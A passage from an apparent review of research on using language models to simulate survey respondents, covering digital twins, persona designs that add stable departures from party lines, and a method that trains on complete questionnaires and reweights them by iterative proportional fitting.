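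Unanswered questions are a smaller concern. Real people skipped 6% of the ANES questions and simulated people skipped almost none, which inflates the coverage gap. Giving the simulated people similar missing answers lowered the models' ANES scores by 0.03 to 0.05 (lower is better), but all six models still did worse than independent draws with missing answers added in the same way.

### Simulating particular people

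The coverage gap does not depend on which simulated person represents which real one. Other studies build each simulated respondent, which researchers call a digital twin, from one real person's data and compare its answers with that person's own. Companies already sell this technique.

The best-known study of this kind is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games with real money, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

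The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, prompted with demographics, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview transcript, or both the survey answers and the transcript. For each of 150 survey questions, the researchers left that question's answer out of the prompt and removed questions that closely matched the interview. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on other participants' answers to the same questions.

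| | Demographics | Self-description | Interview and survey answers | Fine-tuned, interview and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the person's own | 60.4% | 59.7% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 79.5% after two weeks |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
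| Variance on the main dimension | 43% | 21% | 24% | 21% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation with ideology | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which is the simulation's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. Such ratios can be high even when every simulated person gives the same answers. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time, which is a ratio of 75%.

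Interviews and survey answers improved the joint structure as well as the accuracy. Agreement between the simulated and human patterns of correlations rose from 0.77 with demographics alone to 0.93, but the simulated correlations were still 1.74 times as strong as the human ones. Park and colleagues also compared the full table of answer combinations for each of 2,556 pairs of questions. After they adjusted every table to the human marginals, the simulation's tables differed from the participants' tables by an average total variation distance of 0.10. The participants' own answers two weeks later differed from their original answers by 0.03.

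The self-description column shows that a single measure can mislead. Its correlations are the closest to the human level, but its answers are the least accurate and least varied. Park and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to noise.

### Why accuracy does not guarantee the right structure

To be right as often as possible, a predictor has to give each person's most likely answer. If many people share the same most likely answers, their simulated versions will be identical. In the earlier example of two parties of equal size, 80% of one and 20% of the other support each of two policies, and opinions on the two policies are unrelated within each party. The table compares three ways of simulating these people.

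| | Correct answers | Support for each policy | Support exactly one policy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | | 50% | 32% | 0.36 |
| Each person's most likely answer | 80% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Answers drawn from the party's percentages | 68% | 50% | 32% | 0.36 |
| Real people's full answers, assigned to the wrong people | 50% | 50% | 32% | 0.36 |

The most accurate method is the worst at reproducing the population's structure. It gives every member of a party the same answers, and no one in its simulated population supports only one policy. Drawing answers at random restores the structure but lowers the accuracy, since a random draw from an 80/20 split matches the person's answer only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The method in the last row reproduces the real population exactly, but its answers match individuals' answers no better than a coin flip.

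Much of the excess correlation in the interview study arises this way. Park and colleagues trained a conventional model (gradient-boosted decision trees) on other participants' answers. It was right 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude with interview and survey answers, and its correlations were 1.45 times the human level. They therefore attribute only the remaining factor, 1.74/1.45 or about 1.2, to the language model. With demographics alone, the factor is about 2. Repeat runs also suggest that the simulations give best guesses. The interview-based simulations repeated their answers 96% of the time, whereas participants asked again after two weeks repeated theirs 80% of the time.

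A test in Taiwan found a related trade-off between accuracy and variety. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models each respondent's background and answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey. The models predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions. The prompt also included the overall percentages for those questions, so the models could at least have chosen the most common answer every time.

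| | Correct answers | Spread relative to real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest trained on other respondents | 58.3% | 0.72 |

The random forest was the most accurate, but two of the three language models came closer to the spread of the real answers. Ku and colleagues conclude that predicted answers vary too little partly because of how prediction works, and not only because of language models.

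Accuracy also varied widely by topic. The language models correctly predicted 67% of answers about which party best improves welfare, an opinion closely tied to party support. Taiwan's central political question asks people to place themselves on an 11-point scale from independence to unification. On that question, the language models predicted 23% of answers correctly and the random forest 56%. Removing safety training, which might make models evasive on such a sensitive question, gave inconsistent results. Accuracy on the question rose from 12.0% to 18.5% for Gemma and fell from 28.2% to 18.6% for gpt-oss. The study scores each predicted answer separately, so it doesn't test whether the 14 predictions for one person fit together as real answers do.

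### Funhouse mirrors

The evidence that casts the most doubt on digital twins comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025). They built twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. For each twin, they gave GPT-4.1 one person's complete answers, about 128,000 characters. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms, and gave the twins the same tasks.

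Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale's range. An answer of 6 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins who also gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, GPT-4.1 | 0.734 | 0.080 |
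| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers left accuracy almost unchanged but improved the correlation. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on full data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is wrong by one point, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

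This correlation is stricter than one that some studies use, which compares a person's answers with their twin's across questions. Some statements get more agreement than others from nearly everybody. A simulator that gives everyone the average answer to each question can therefore correlate well with every person across questions, even though it reproduces no differences between people.

Peng and colleagues identify five distortions:

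- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to GPT-4.1's answers without any personal information than to the answers of the people they represented.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer still to those of simulations based only on demographics.
- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
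- Ideological bias: the twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and failed to reproduce some well-known biases in human choices.

The first two distortions most directly affect joint structure. Pulling everyone towards the same default removes unusual combinations of answers, and relying on demographics strengthens the correlations that demographics produce.

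Park and colleagues repeated these tests on their own simulations and got better results. Simulations given interview and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time. For simulations given only demographics, the figures were 61% and 75%. The newer model may explain some of the improvement, but Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had a correlation above 0.232. The questions probably matter more, because Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from interviews and other attitude questions, while Peng and colleagues used new tasks that often had little to do with the original 500 answers. In the economic games, where Park's participants made real decisions, the richer data did not improve accuracy either.

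### Do the same groups of people emerge?

Researchers often use surveys to sort people into types, such as voters with similar concerns. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated answers lead to the same types. They built personas from what members of LISS, a long-running panel of Dutch households, had reported before 2023. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted later answers for 500 people in each of two tasks. The prompts contained background traits alone, a written profile based on earlier answers, or the profile plus the earlier answers most relevant to the new questions.

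Personas improved the marginals considerably when the model predicted answers to the panel's regular questionnaires. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human percentages fell from 0.53 with no personal information to 0.30 with the best persona, but the share of matching answers rose only from 48% to 54%.

The researchers then clustered the real people by their answers, clustered the personas separately, and compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. This index is based on how often the two groupings agree about whether a pair of people belongs together. It is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. Eleven of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored 0.011 or less. The exception, Claude Haiku with a profile and earlier answers chosen by shared words, scored 0.133, give or take about 0.07.

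Part of the reason may be that the personas were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers, who help distinguish the groups. Small changes in the data can move people between groups, so it is hard to say how bad the scores are without knowing how well the groups from two rounds of human answers would agree.

A low index also has two possible causes. The simulated population may lack the real types, or it may contain them in the right proportions but assign them to the wrong people, as in the last row of the two-party table. The second error would make predictions about particular people unreliable but would not affect a study of the whole population. Calculating the coverage gap for Jia and colleagues' personas would help distinguish the two causes, because the gap does not depend on which persona is paired with which person.

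## An experiment that gives simulated people stable differences

Digital twins get their individuality from interviews or hundreds of earlier answers, which most researchers don't have for the people they want to simulate. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person a random set of departures from the party line and kept that set fixed every time the person answered. They didn't use any real respondent's answers in the descriptions. The idea comes from a long-running debate in political science about how ordinary citizens form opinions.

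### How loosely opinions are tied together

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. He measured it among candidates for the US Congress in 1958 and in a national sample of the public. The table gives the average association between answers, where 0 means none.

| Answers compared | Candidates | Public |
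|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign-policy issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign-policy issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Opinions on two domestic issues were less closely related among the public than opinions on a domestic and a foreign issue were among the candidates. Converse argued that this was because a small number of people combine opinions into packages, and everyone else has to learn from them which opinions belong together. People who pay little attention to politics never learn this.

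Weak correlations across a population could also mean that each voter holds a firm but unusual combination of views. Converse rejected this reading because people's answers were so unstable. When interviewers returned about two years later, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side on a typical issue, compared with the 10 expected by chance. He also found that people's first and second answers predicted their third equally well. If opinions had drifted gradually, the first answers would have been worse predictors. The pattern suggested that some people never change their minds and the rest answer at random. If the random answers split evenly, 13 in 20 people taking the same side would mean that only about 30% had a real opinion on a typical issue.

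Later researchers objected that a person with a firm opinion can still misread a question or hesitate between two options. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged answers to several questions on the same topic to reduce this measurement error, and found that stable opinions on broad issues were widespread. The debate continues, and Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, report that about 25% of respondents change their answer when an interviewer repeats a question, and that this has been true for at least 75 years.

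*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates how much each possible explanation contributes, using 13 policy questions that 513 Americans answered twice in early 2014. A single left–right dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in answers, and instability for 45%. The remaining 42% came from stable views that a person's other opinions did not predict.

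Bang and colleagues accept Converse's finding about constraint but not his conclusion about instability. In their method, people who ignore politics have unusual and stable opinions, a combination Converse ruled out.

### Simulated publics with too much party

Bang and colleagues used three US surveys, each with questions from five issue areas:

- a policy survey, in which 622 people recruited online answered 14 items on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care, and most answered them again ten days later;
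- the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), with 12 items and 856 respondents from a national probability sample;
- a spending survey, in which 1,284 people gave their views on federal spending in each area.

They used half of each survey for any tuning or calibration and the other half for testing. Each simulated person had the demographic traits, party and ideology of a test respondent. The table shows the results as multiples of the human values.

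| Model and survey | Correlation between issue areas | Gap between parties | Variance explained by party | Spread within parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, policy | 1.73 | 1.84 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, GSS | 2.36 | 1.39 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, policy | 2.80 | 1.76 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, GSS | 3.23 | 1.56 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
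| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, policy | 4.65 | 2.23 | 7.56 | 0.41 |
| A second human sample | 0.98–1.08 | 0.98–1.09 | 1.01–1.20 | 1.00–1.04 |

Every model made the public look more like Converse's candidates than his voters. GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed frontier model from OpenAI that answered all of a person's items in one call, was the most extreme on every measure. Correlations within an issue area, which are also high among real people, were less inflated, at 1.2 to 2.4 times the human level for the two open models.

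The problem extends beyond American parties. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from descriptions of European Social Survey participants in 28 countries. With GPT-5-mini, the descriptions accounted for 2.4 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real participants' answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they accounted for 3.2 times as much. The simulated answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the human answers.

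One possible remedy is to remove partisan cues from the description. In the simulated social network of *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), full partisan profiles exaggerated the gap in feelings towards the two parties. Removing only the marker of hostility between parties brought the gap to the level in the ANES, but removing more cues pushed it below that. Removing cues can therefore adjust the average gap, but choosing how many to remove requires already knowing the human figure. It also gives the model no new information about how members of the same party differ.

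### Why adding noise is a poor remedy

Test-retest reliability shows whether the variety in a simulated population comes from differences between people or from randomness in each person's answers. Bang and colleagues calculate it for each item as

reliability = Var(E[x]) / (Var(E[x]) + E[Var(x)]),

where x is a simulated person's answer. Var(E[x]) is the variance between different people's average answers, and E[Var(x)] is the average variance of one person's repeated answers. The result equals the correlation between two independent rounds of answers. Bang and colleagues average it over the items and divide it by the correlation between real people's first and second answers, so 1 is the human level. Because real people sometimes change their minds between surveys, the human figure slightly understates how consistent their answers are.

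The simulations use two yes/no items on which half the population says yes. In the first simulation below, every person has a 90% chance of giving their party's answer to each item. A temperature of about 2.6 would lower that chance to 70%. In the last simulation, people are as consistent as in the first, but 37.5% of them lean towards different parties on the two items.

| | Chance of a person's likelier answer | People who lean the same way on both items | Correlation between items | Reliability |
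|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party stereotypes | 90% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Stereotypes at higher temperature | 70% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stable personal differences | 90% | 62.5% | 0.16 | 0.64 |

If the human correlation is 0.16, the last two simulations both reproduce it. But in the noisy one, 42% of the simulated people would change their answer if asked again, compared with 18% in the other.

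Raising the temperature can't create differences between people because it only spreads out the probabilities a model already has. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes repeated draws as noise around one fixed judgment. In that study, a model's ratings hardly changed across temperatures from 0 to 2.

Diversity instructions have a similar weakness. Bang and colleagues reminded the model that real people often hold mixed views, but they used the same reminder for every simulated person and didn't specify where any of them disagreed with their party. Without further processing, the reminder lowered correlations between issue areas by at most about 15%. It also made members of the same party slightly more alike in every combination of model and survey.

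Backstories differ from person to person, but one with no politics in it does little to make the model give someone a firm, unexpected view on bank regulation. Bang and colleagues tested first-person summaries of the profile, backstories written by the model, and Anthology, which matches ready-made backstories to respondents. The table shows how these remedies did on the policy survey after calibration to the human percentages within each party. Correlation error is the distance between the human and simulated correlation matrices.

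| Description | Qwen: correlation error | Qwen: reliability | Gemma: correlation error | Gemma: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.64 | 0.98 |
| Demographics, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 2.51 | 0.90 |
| Diversity instruction, best of five wordings | 1.49 | 0.42 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| First-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.33 | 2.14 | 0.85 |
| Model-written life story | 1.46 | 0.43 | 2.62 | 0.98 |
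| Anthology | 1.87 | 0.59 | 1.84 | 0.61 |
| A second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

On Qwen, the remedies left reliability at 33% to 59% of the human level. When the simulated people answered twice, between 14.9% and 18.1% of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale, compared with 8.1% among real respondents, so a simulated panel would show opinion changes that never happened.

Noise doesn't explain everything in this table, since Gemma was much more consistent than Qwen and its correlations still mostly stayed far from the human ones. Qwen's reliability was only 0.52 with demographics alone, and it dropped further with the remedies. We can't attribute that drop to the wording of the prompts, because each remedy also used whatever temperature or sharpening setting had worked best in tuning.

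### Drawing a person's departures from the party line

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) had suggested choosing a simulated person's general features from a wide range and the specific ones from a narrow range, so that the person stays coherent. Bang and colleagues' method, latent-predisposition personas, follows a similar principle. For each person, a random generator draws three kinds of "latent" traits, which the survey doesn't record, and adds them to the demographic profile.

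1. Political engagement is high for 25% of people, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
2. Six values, such as tradition, security and fairness, are each "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important, with equal probability.
3. In each issue area, the person's views are about the same as those of people with similar politics, or somewhat or noticeably more liberal or conservative.

To choose the departures in the third step, the generator draws a number z from a standard bell curve for each issue area. The departure is "somewhat" if z is between 0.4k and 1.2k from zero and "noticeable" if it is farther away. The scale k is 1.6 for medium engagement and 0.6 for low engagement, which gives the following shares.

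| Engagement | About the same | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No departures stated | | |
| Medium | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Low | 19% | 34% | 47% |

One of the personas for the policy survey contains the following information, which the actual prompt gives in full sentences.

| Part of the description | Content |
|---|---|
| Demographics | White man in his thirties, college education, strong Democrat, liberal |
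| Engagement | Rarely follows politics; decides issue by issue, from experience and gut feeling |
| Very important values | Making his own choices; fairness and equal opportunity |
| Somewhat important values | Tradition; helping people close to him |
| Less important values | Safety and stability; personal success |
| Climate and environment | Somewhat more conservative than people with similar politics |
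| Banks and Wall Street | Noticeably more liberal |
| Transport and infrastructure spending | Noticeably more liberal |
| Veterans' care | Somewhat more conservative |
| Taxes | Noticeably more conservative |

The model reads this description with one survey item at a time, and the researchers record the probability of each answer option. They then sharpen the probabilities, which makes each person more consistent:

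p̃ₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/τ), with τ = 0.15.

This is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.15. Probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% become 69%, 28% and 3%, and the chance that two draws agree rises from 35% to 55%. The descriptions must already differ before this sharpening, because otherwise it would just make stereotypes more rigid.

The last step corrects the percentages for each item by monotone transport, which moves answers along the scale without reversing the order of any two people. Suppose 20% of simulated answers are "oppose", 20% "unsure" and 60% "support", and the human shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. To match the human shares, the method changes every "unsure" to "oppose" and one third of "support" answers to "unsure". It applies the same rule to everyone, so people who were more likely than others to support the policy still are. But each "support" answer has a one-in-three chance of changing,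 which puts back some of the randomness that sharpening removed.

The human shares can be toplines or crosstabs by party. With crosstabs, the researchers fit separate rules for Democrats, independents and Republicans. Both toplines and crosstabs came from the tuning half of the same survey, a closer match than a pollster could usually get. When Bang and colleagues instead calibrated the GSS simulation with results from 2022, the new personas still had the lowest correlation error at human-level reliability.

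### Comparing methods at equal reliability

Because noise weakens correlations, a method can reduce its correlation error by making the simulated people less consistent. To prevent this, Bang and colleagues ran every kind of description through a range of settings, from strong sharpening to high temperature, and compared the correlation errors where each method reached 90% of human reliability. The table shows the results after calibration to party crosstabs.

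| Survey and model | Second human sample | Latent-predisposition personas | Best other description | New personas lowest in resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 100% |
| Policy, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 | 100% |
| GSS, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 100% |
| GSS, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 100% |
| Spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 95% |
| Spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 76% |

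The new personas had the lowest error in all six combinations, and again when the researchers lowered the target to 80% of human reliability. They closed 18% to 66% of the gap between the best other description and a second human sample. Their errors were still 1.3 to 2.2 times those between two human samples.

A researcher who needs only a single round of answers gains less from the new personas. With each method at its preferred setting, the new personas had a correlation error of 1.68 on the policy survey with Qwen, and the alternatives ranged from 1.46 to 1.87, with no clear difference between them. The new personas' advantage in correlations was statistically clear only on the GSS with Gemma. They did add consistency, with reliability at 95% of the human level.

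Bang and colleagues also checked whether the consistency depended on repeating the same prompt. With reworded questions, the new personas still reached up to 90% of human reliability on Qwen, while the best alternative reached 86%. On Gemma, the personas were too consistent because the researchers used the amount of sharpening they had chosen for Qwen. Only 0.4% of the personas' answers crossed the midpoint when they answered a second time.

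The result for Gemma also depends on the published percentages. Without calibration, the new personas had an error of 2.13 on the policy survey at 90% of human reliability, and Anthology had 2.12. With Qwen, the new personas still had a lower error than Anthology, at 1.87 compared with 2.32.

### News frames and a closed model

Researchers also use simulated publics to test messages. In the original spending survey, some respondents first read a news-style text about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. The texts changed support for spending on their own topics by an average of only 0.10 standard deviations. Bang and colleagues simulated 400 people for each text. They fitted the calibration to a simulated group that read no text and applied it unchanged to every group, so that the calibration could not create or remove an effect.

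With ordinary demographic descriptions, Qwen's simulated people reacted to the texts by 0.64 standard deviations and Gemma's by 0.45. The new personas reduced these reactions to 0.39 and 0.31 but kept the pattern of which texts affected which kinds of spending. That pattern correlated with the human one at 0.84 for Qwen and 0.70 for Gemma. Someone comparing messages might get a useful ranking from these simulations, but the predicted effects would be three to four times too large.

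GPT-6.1-Sol gave mixed results on the policy survey. It returned answers without probabilities, so the researchers could not sharpen them, and they had to choose a new scale for the departures. After calibration to toplines, the new personas had a lower correlation error than the best alternative (2.47 compared with 3.91), but after calibration to party crosstabs their error was higher (2.22 compared with 1.91). GPT-6.1-Sol applied each stated departure to every item in the issue area, which made correlations within areas about twice as strong as in the human data. Its answers were at least as consistent as people's with every kind of description, so low reliability is not a general feature of language models.

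### Does the method assume what it sets out to show?

Telling a model that a Democrat is unusually conservative on taxes will loosen the link between taxes and party. A sceptic could say that Bang and colleagues found a theory of public opinion in the answers only because they had written it into the prompts. They also tried 32 versions of the description on the tuning half of the policy survey, using respondents' individual answers, whereas the alternatives had at most five wordings.

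The selection can't explain the results on the other two surveys, where the researchers changed only the names of the issue areas. Weakening the correlations didn't guarantee success either, because the target was the human pattern and a simulation's correlations can be weaker than those in people's answers. Bang and colleagues tested which parts of the description mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time on the policy survey, while keeping the sharpening and calibration.

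| Description | Qwen: correlation error | Qwen: reliability | Gemma: correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| Same scale of departures for everyone | 1.60 | 0.84 | 1.79 |
| Without values | 1.78 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Without issue departures | 1.85 | 0.83 | 2.36 |
| Random hobbies and routines instead | 2.10 | 0.80 | 2.51 |
| Demographics only | 2.46 | 0.86 | 2.71 |

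The issue departures matter most, especially for Gemma. But even irrelevant details such as hobbies produced nearly half of the improvement on Qwen, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from giving simulated people any lasting difference.

The lower error does not require the link between engagement and departures, the part of the method closest to Converse. At 90% of human reliability, the version with the same scale for everyone had a slightly lower error in three of the six combinations and a slightly higher one in two. In the sixth, the GSS with Qwen, it could not reach that reliability. The link did help on the spending survey with Qwen, where correlations between issue areas were 91% of the human level with it and 58% without it. Changing the shares of high, medium and low engagement changed the error by less than 0.1. The experiment therefore supports stable personal differences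 much more strongly than Converse's account of who has them.

On Qwen, the language model contributed little to the improvement. Bang and colleagues left each person's random departures out of the prompt and used them to directly shift the answer probabilities the model gave from demographic descriptions. At 90% of human reliability, this lowered the error from 2.51 to 1.74, close to the full method's 1.65. On Gemma, it lowered the error only from 2.51 to 2.46, compared with 1.70 for the full method, so the improvement there did depend on the model reading a description of the departures.

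Human data are another reason to doubt the engagement assumption. Lauderdale and colleagues divided their respondents by political knowledge. The stable personal share is 100% minus the other two shares.

| | Ideology | Stable personal views | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High knowledge | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| Low knowledge | 12% | 37% | 51% |

Knowledgeable people had about as much stable, personal variation as everyone else, but the method gives its most engaged personas none. Less knowledgeable people were also less consistent, but the method sharpens everyone equally. Bang and colleagues defend the equal sharpening with their own retest data, in which weak partisans were as consistent as strong ones. But none of their surveys measured attention to politics, and party loyalty is a poor substitute for it. They also tried sharpening less engaged people less, which gave no improvement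 on the tuning data.

Values pose a different problem because language models rely on them too heavily. In Suchecki and Florès' simulations, personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in answers with Gemini and about seven tenths with GPT-5-mini, compared with roughly a third among real people. Adding randomly chosen values to a description may therefore replace some of the stereotyping by party with stereotyping by values. This could be why removing the values improved Gemma's results, although Bang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

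Other researchers take hidden traits from data instead of setting them by hand. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) draw value profiles from survey answers in the population they want to simulate. *MetaPersona* (2026) selects traits and the relationships between them from published social science. On a survey of software developers' attitudes to AI tools, this selection method raised a score for agreement with individual answers from 0.073 to 0.320, where 0 is chance-level agreement. It gave no advantage in reproducing the weak relationship between education and support for redistribution.

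Using measured traits would address the objection that the researchers chose convenient ones, but the traits must still affect the right questions. When Bang and colleagues stated departures for only three of the five areas in the policy survey, correlations involving the other two stayed at 1.53 times the human level on Qwen, compared with 1.55 for demographic descriptions. The model did not generalize from a person's unusual views on climate and banks to possible disagreement with their party about taxes. A researcher using this method therefore has to know which issue areas the questionnaire covers and write a departure for each one.

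## An experiment that trains on complete questionnaires

A researcher who has complete questionnaires from real people doesn't have to write each simulated person's departures from the party line by hand, as Bang and colleagues did. A model can learn from the questionnaires which answers go together. Huang and colleagues published a method of this kind in September 2026, called FullRespondent-LLM or FR-LLM. It has three parts:

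1. A marginal model, trained on single answers, estimates how often each group gives each answer.
2. A respondent model, trained on complete questionnaires, generates candidate questionnaires.
3. A reweighting step selects whole candidates so that the final percentages match the marginal model's estimates.

### The marginal model

The marginal model is trained with ordinary single-question fine-tuning, a method Huang and colleagues had already tried to improve with distribution shift alignment. Each prompt contains a person's background and one question, and training raises the probability of the answer that person gave. To simulate a group, such as women aged 60 or over in one country, the researchers average the model's predicted probabilities over the backgrounds of the group's members. These averages become the group's target percentages, and they include no answers from the people in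 the test.

### The respondent model

The respondent model sees the same background and the same question, plus the person's answers to other questions. The chain rule of probability turns such predictions into a joint distribution:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Training puts each person's items in a random order π and adds up the losses for the whole questionnaire:

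loss = −Σ ln p_θ(y_π(s) | x, y_π(1), …, y_π(s−1)), summed over the positions s = 1, …, m.

This loss depends on which answers came from the same person. In the earlier group, 40% say yes to both items, 40% say no to both and 10% give each mixed combination. A model's average loss on the second answer is at least 0.69 if it isn't given the first, but can be as low as 0.50 if it is. The difference, 0.19, is the KL divergence that remained when training used only the percentages for each item.

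Showing an untrained model its earlier answers is not enough to make it reproduce real combinations of answers. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested the decision model Jev on archived Pew surveys. In one case, they started from the real answers to a question about racial discrimination and had Jev answer two more, on the state of race relations and on how to improve them. The total variation distance from the real combinations was 30.7% when Jev answered the question on the state of race relations first and 24.2% in the opposite order. Answering the two questions separately came closer, at 23.1%. In another case, where Jev answered in sequence, 16.1% of simulated people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, compared with 28.0% of real respondents.

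Prompting alone can still help in other ways. *SCBO* (2026) groups similar questions into one prompt and arranges them so that earlier answers can inform later ones, which generally raised accuracy and cut token costs by more than half.

Random ordering is an older idea from machine learning. *MADE* (2015) describes drawing a new order before each training update, and warns that predictions made under different orders may be inconsistent. Wu and Xiao observed this in Jev, where reversing the order of the two race questions changed the simulated population by 11.9%. At least one of the two simulated populations must therefore differ from the real population by about 6% or more.

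FR-LLM allows different orders to give the same questionnaire different probabilities. It draws a fresh order for each candidate, so the simulated population is an average over orders. Training reduces the average of the orders' separate losses, which can never be lower than the loss of the averaged population. The training loss is therefore still a valid guide to the quality of that population, and *Learning-Order Autoregressive Models with Application to Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) uses the same inequality for this purpose. For example, if two orders give a questionnaire probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the average of their losses is 1.61, while their average probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39.

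### Reweighting whole questionnaires

The candidates may contain realistic combinations in the wrong proportions. Changing individual answers would correct the percentages but could break the links between them, so FR-LLM changes how often it uses each complete questionnaire. With P for the distribution of candidates, it looks for the distribution Q that solves

minimise Σ Q(y) × ln(Q(y) / P(y)), where Q has the target percentage for every answer to every item.

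The solution multiplies each candidate's probability by one factor for each of its answers:

Q(y) = P(y) × exp(λ₁(y₁) + λ₂(y₂) + … + λₘ(yₘ)) / Z.

Each λ is a number attached to one answer option, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. No factor depends on two answers at once, so the reweighting adds no new links between items.

Iterative proportional fitting finds the factors by correcting one item at a time and repeating. Suppose 50% of the candidates in a town support a tram line and 60% support a new library, but the targets are 60% and 70%. The first step multiplies tram supporters' weights by 60/50 and opponents' by 40/50. This raises library support to 64%, so the next step multiplies library supporters' weights by 70/64 and opponents' by 30/36. All figures below are percentages.

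| | Both | Tram only | Library only | Neither | Tram total | Library total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Correct the tram | 48 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 60 | 64 |
| Correct the library | 52.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 20 | 62.5 | 70 |
| Correct the tram again | 50.4 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 60 | 69.1 |
| Correct the library again | 51.1 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 60.4 | 70 |
| Limit | 50.8 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 60 | 70 |

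Once the corrections converge, supporting the tram rather than opposing it multiplies a candidate's weight by 1.32, and supporting the library multiplies it by 1.38. As *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (2016) explains, each correction is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that gets one set of totals right. Repeating the corrections leads to the smallest change that gets both sets right.

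The reweighting preserves the odds ratio, a measure of association that equals 1 when two answers are unrelated. For the candidates it is (40 × 30) / (10 × 20) = 6, and it is still 6 at the limit. The two targets alone allow any value from 30% to 60%, so the odds ratio learned by the respondent model determines the final 50.8%. Correlations can change a little because they also depend on the percentages, and here the correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.39.

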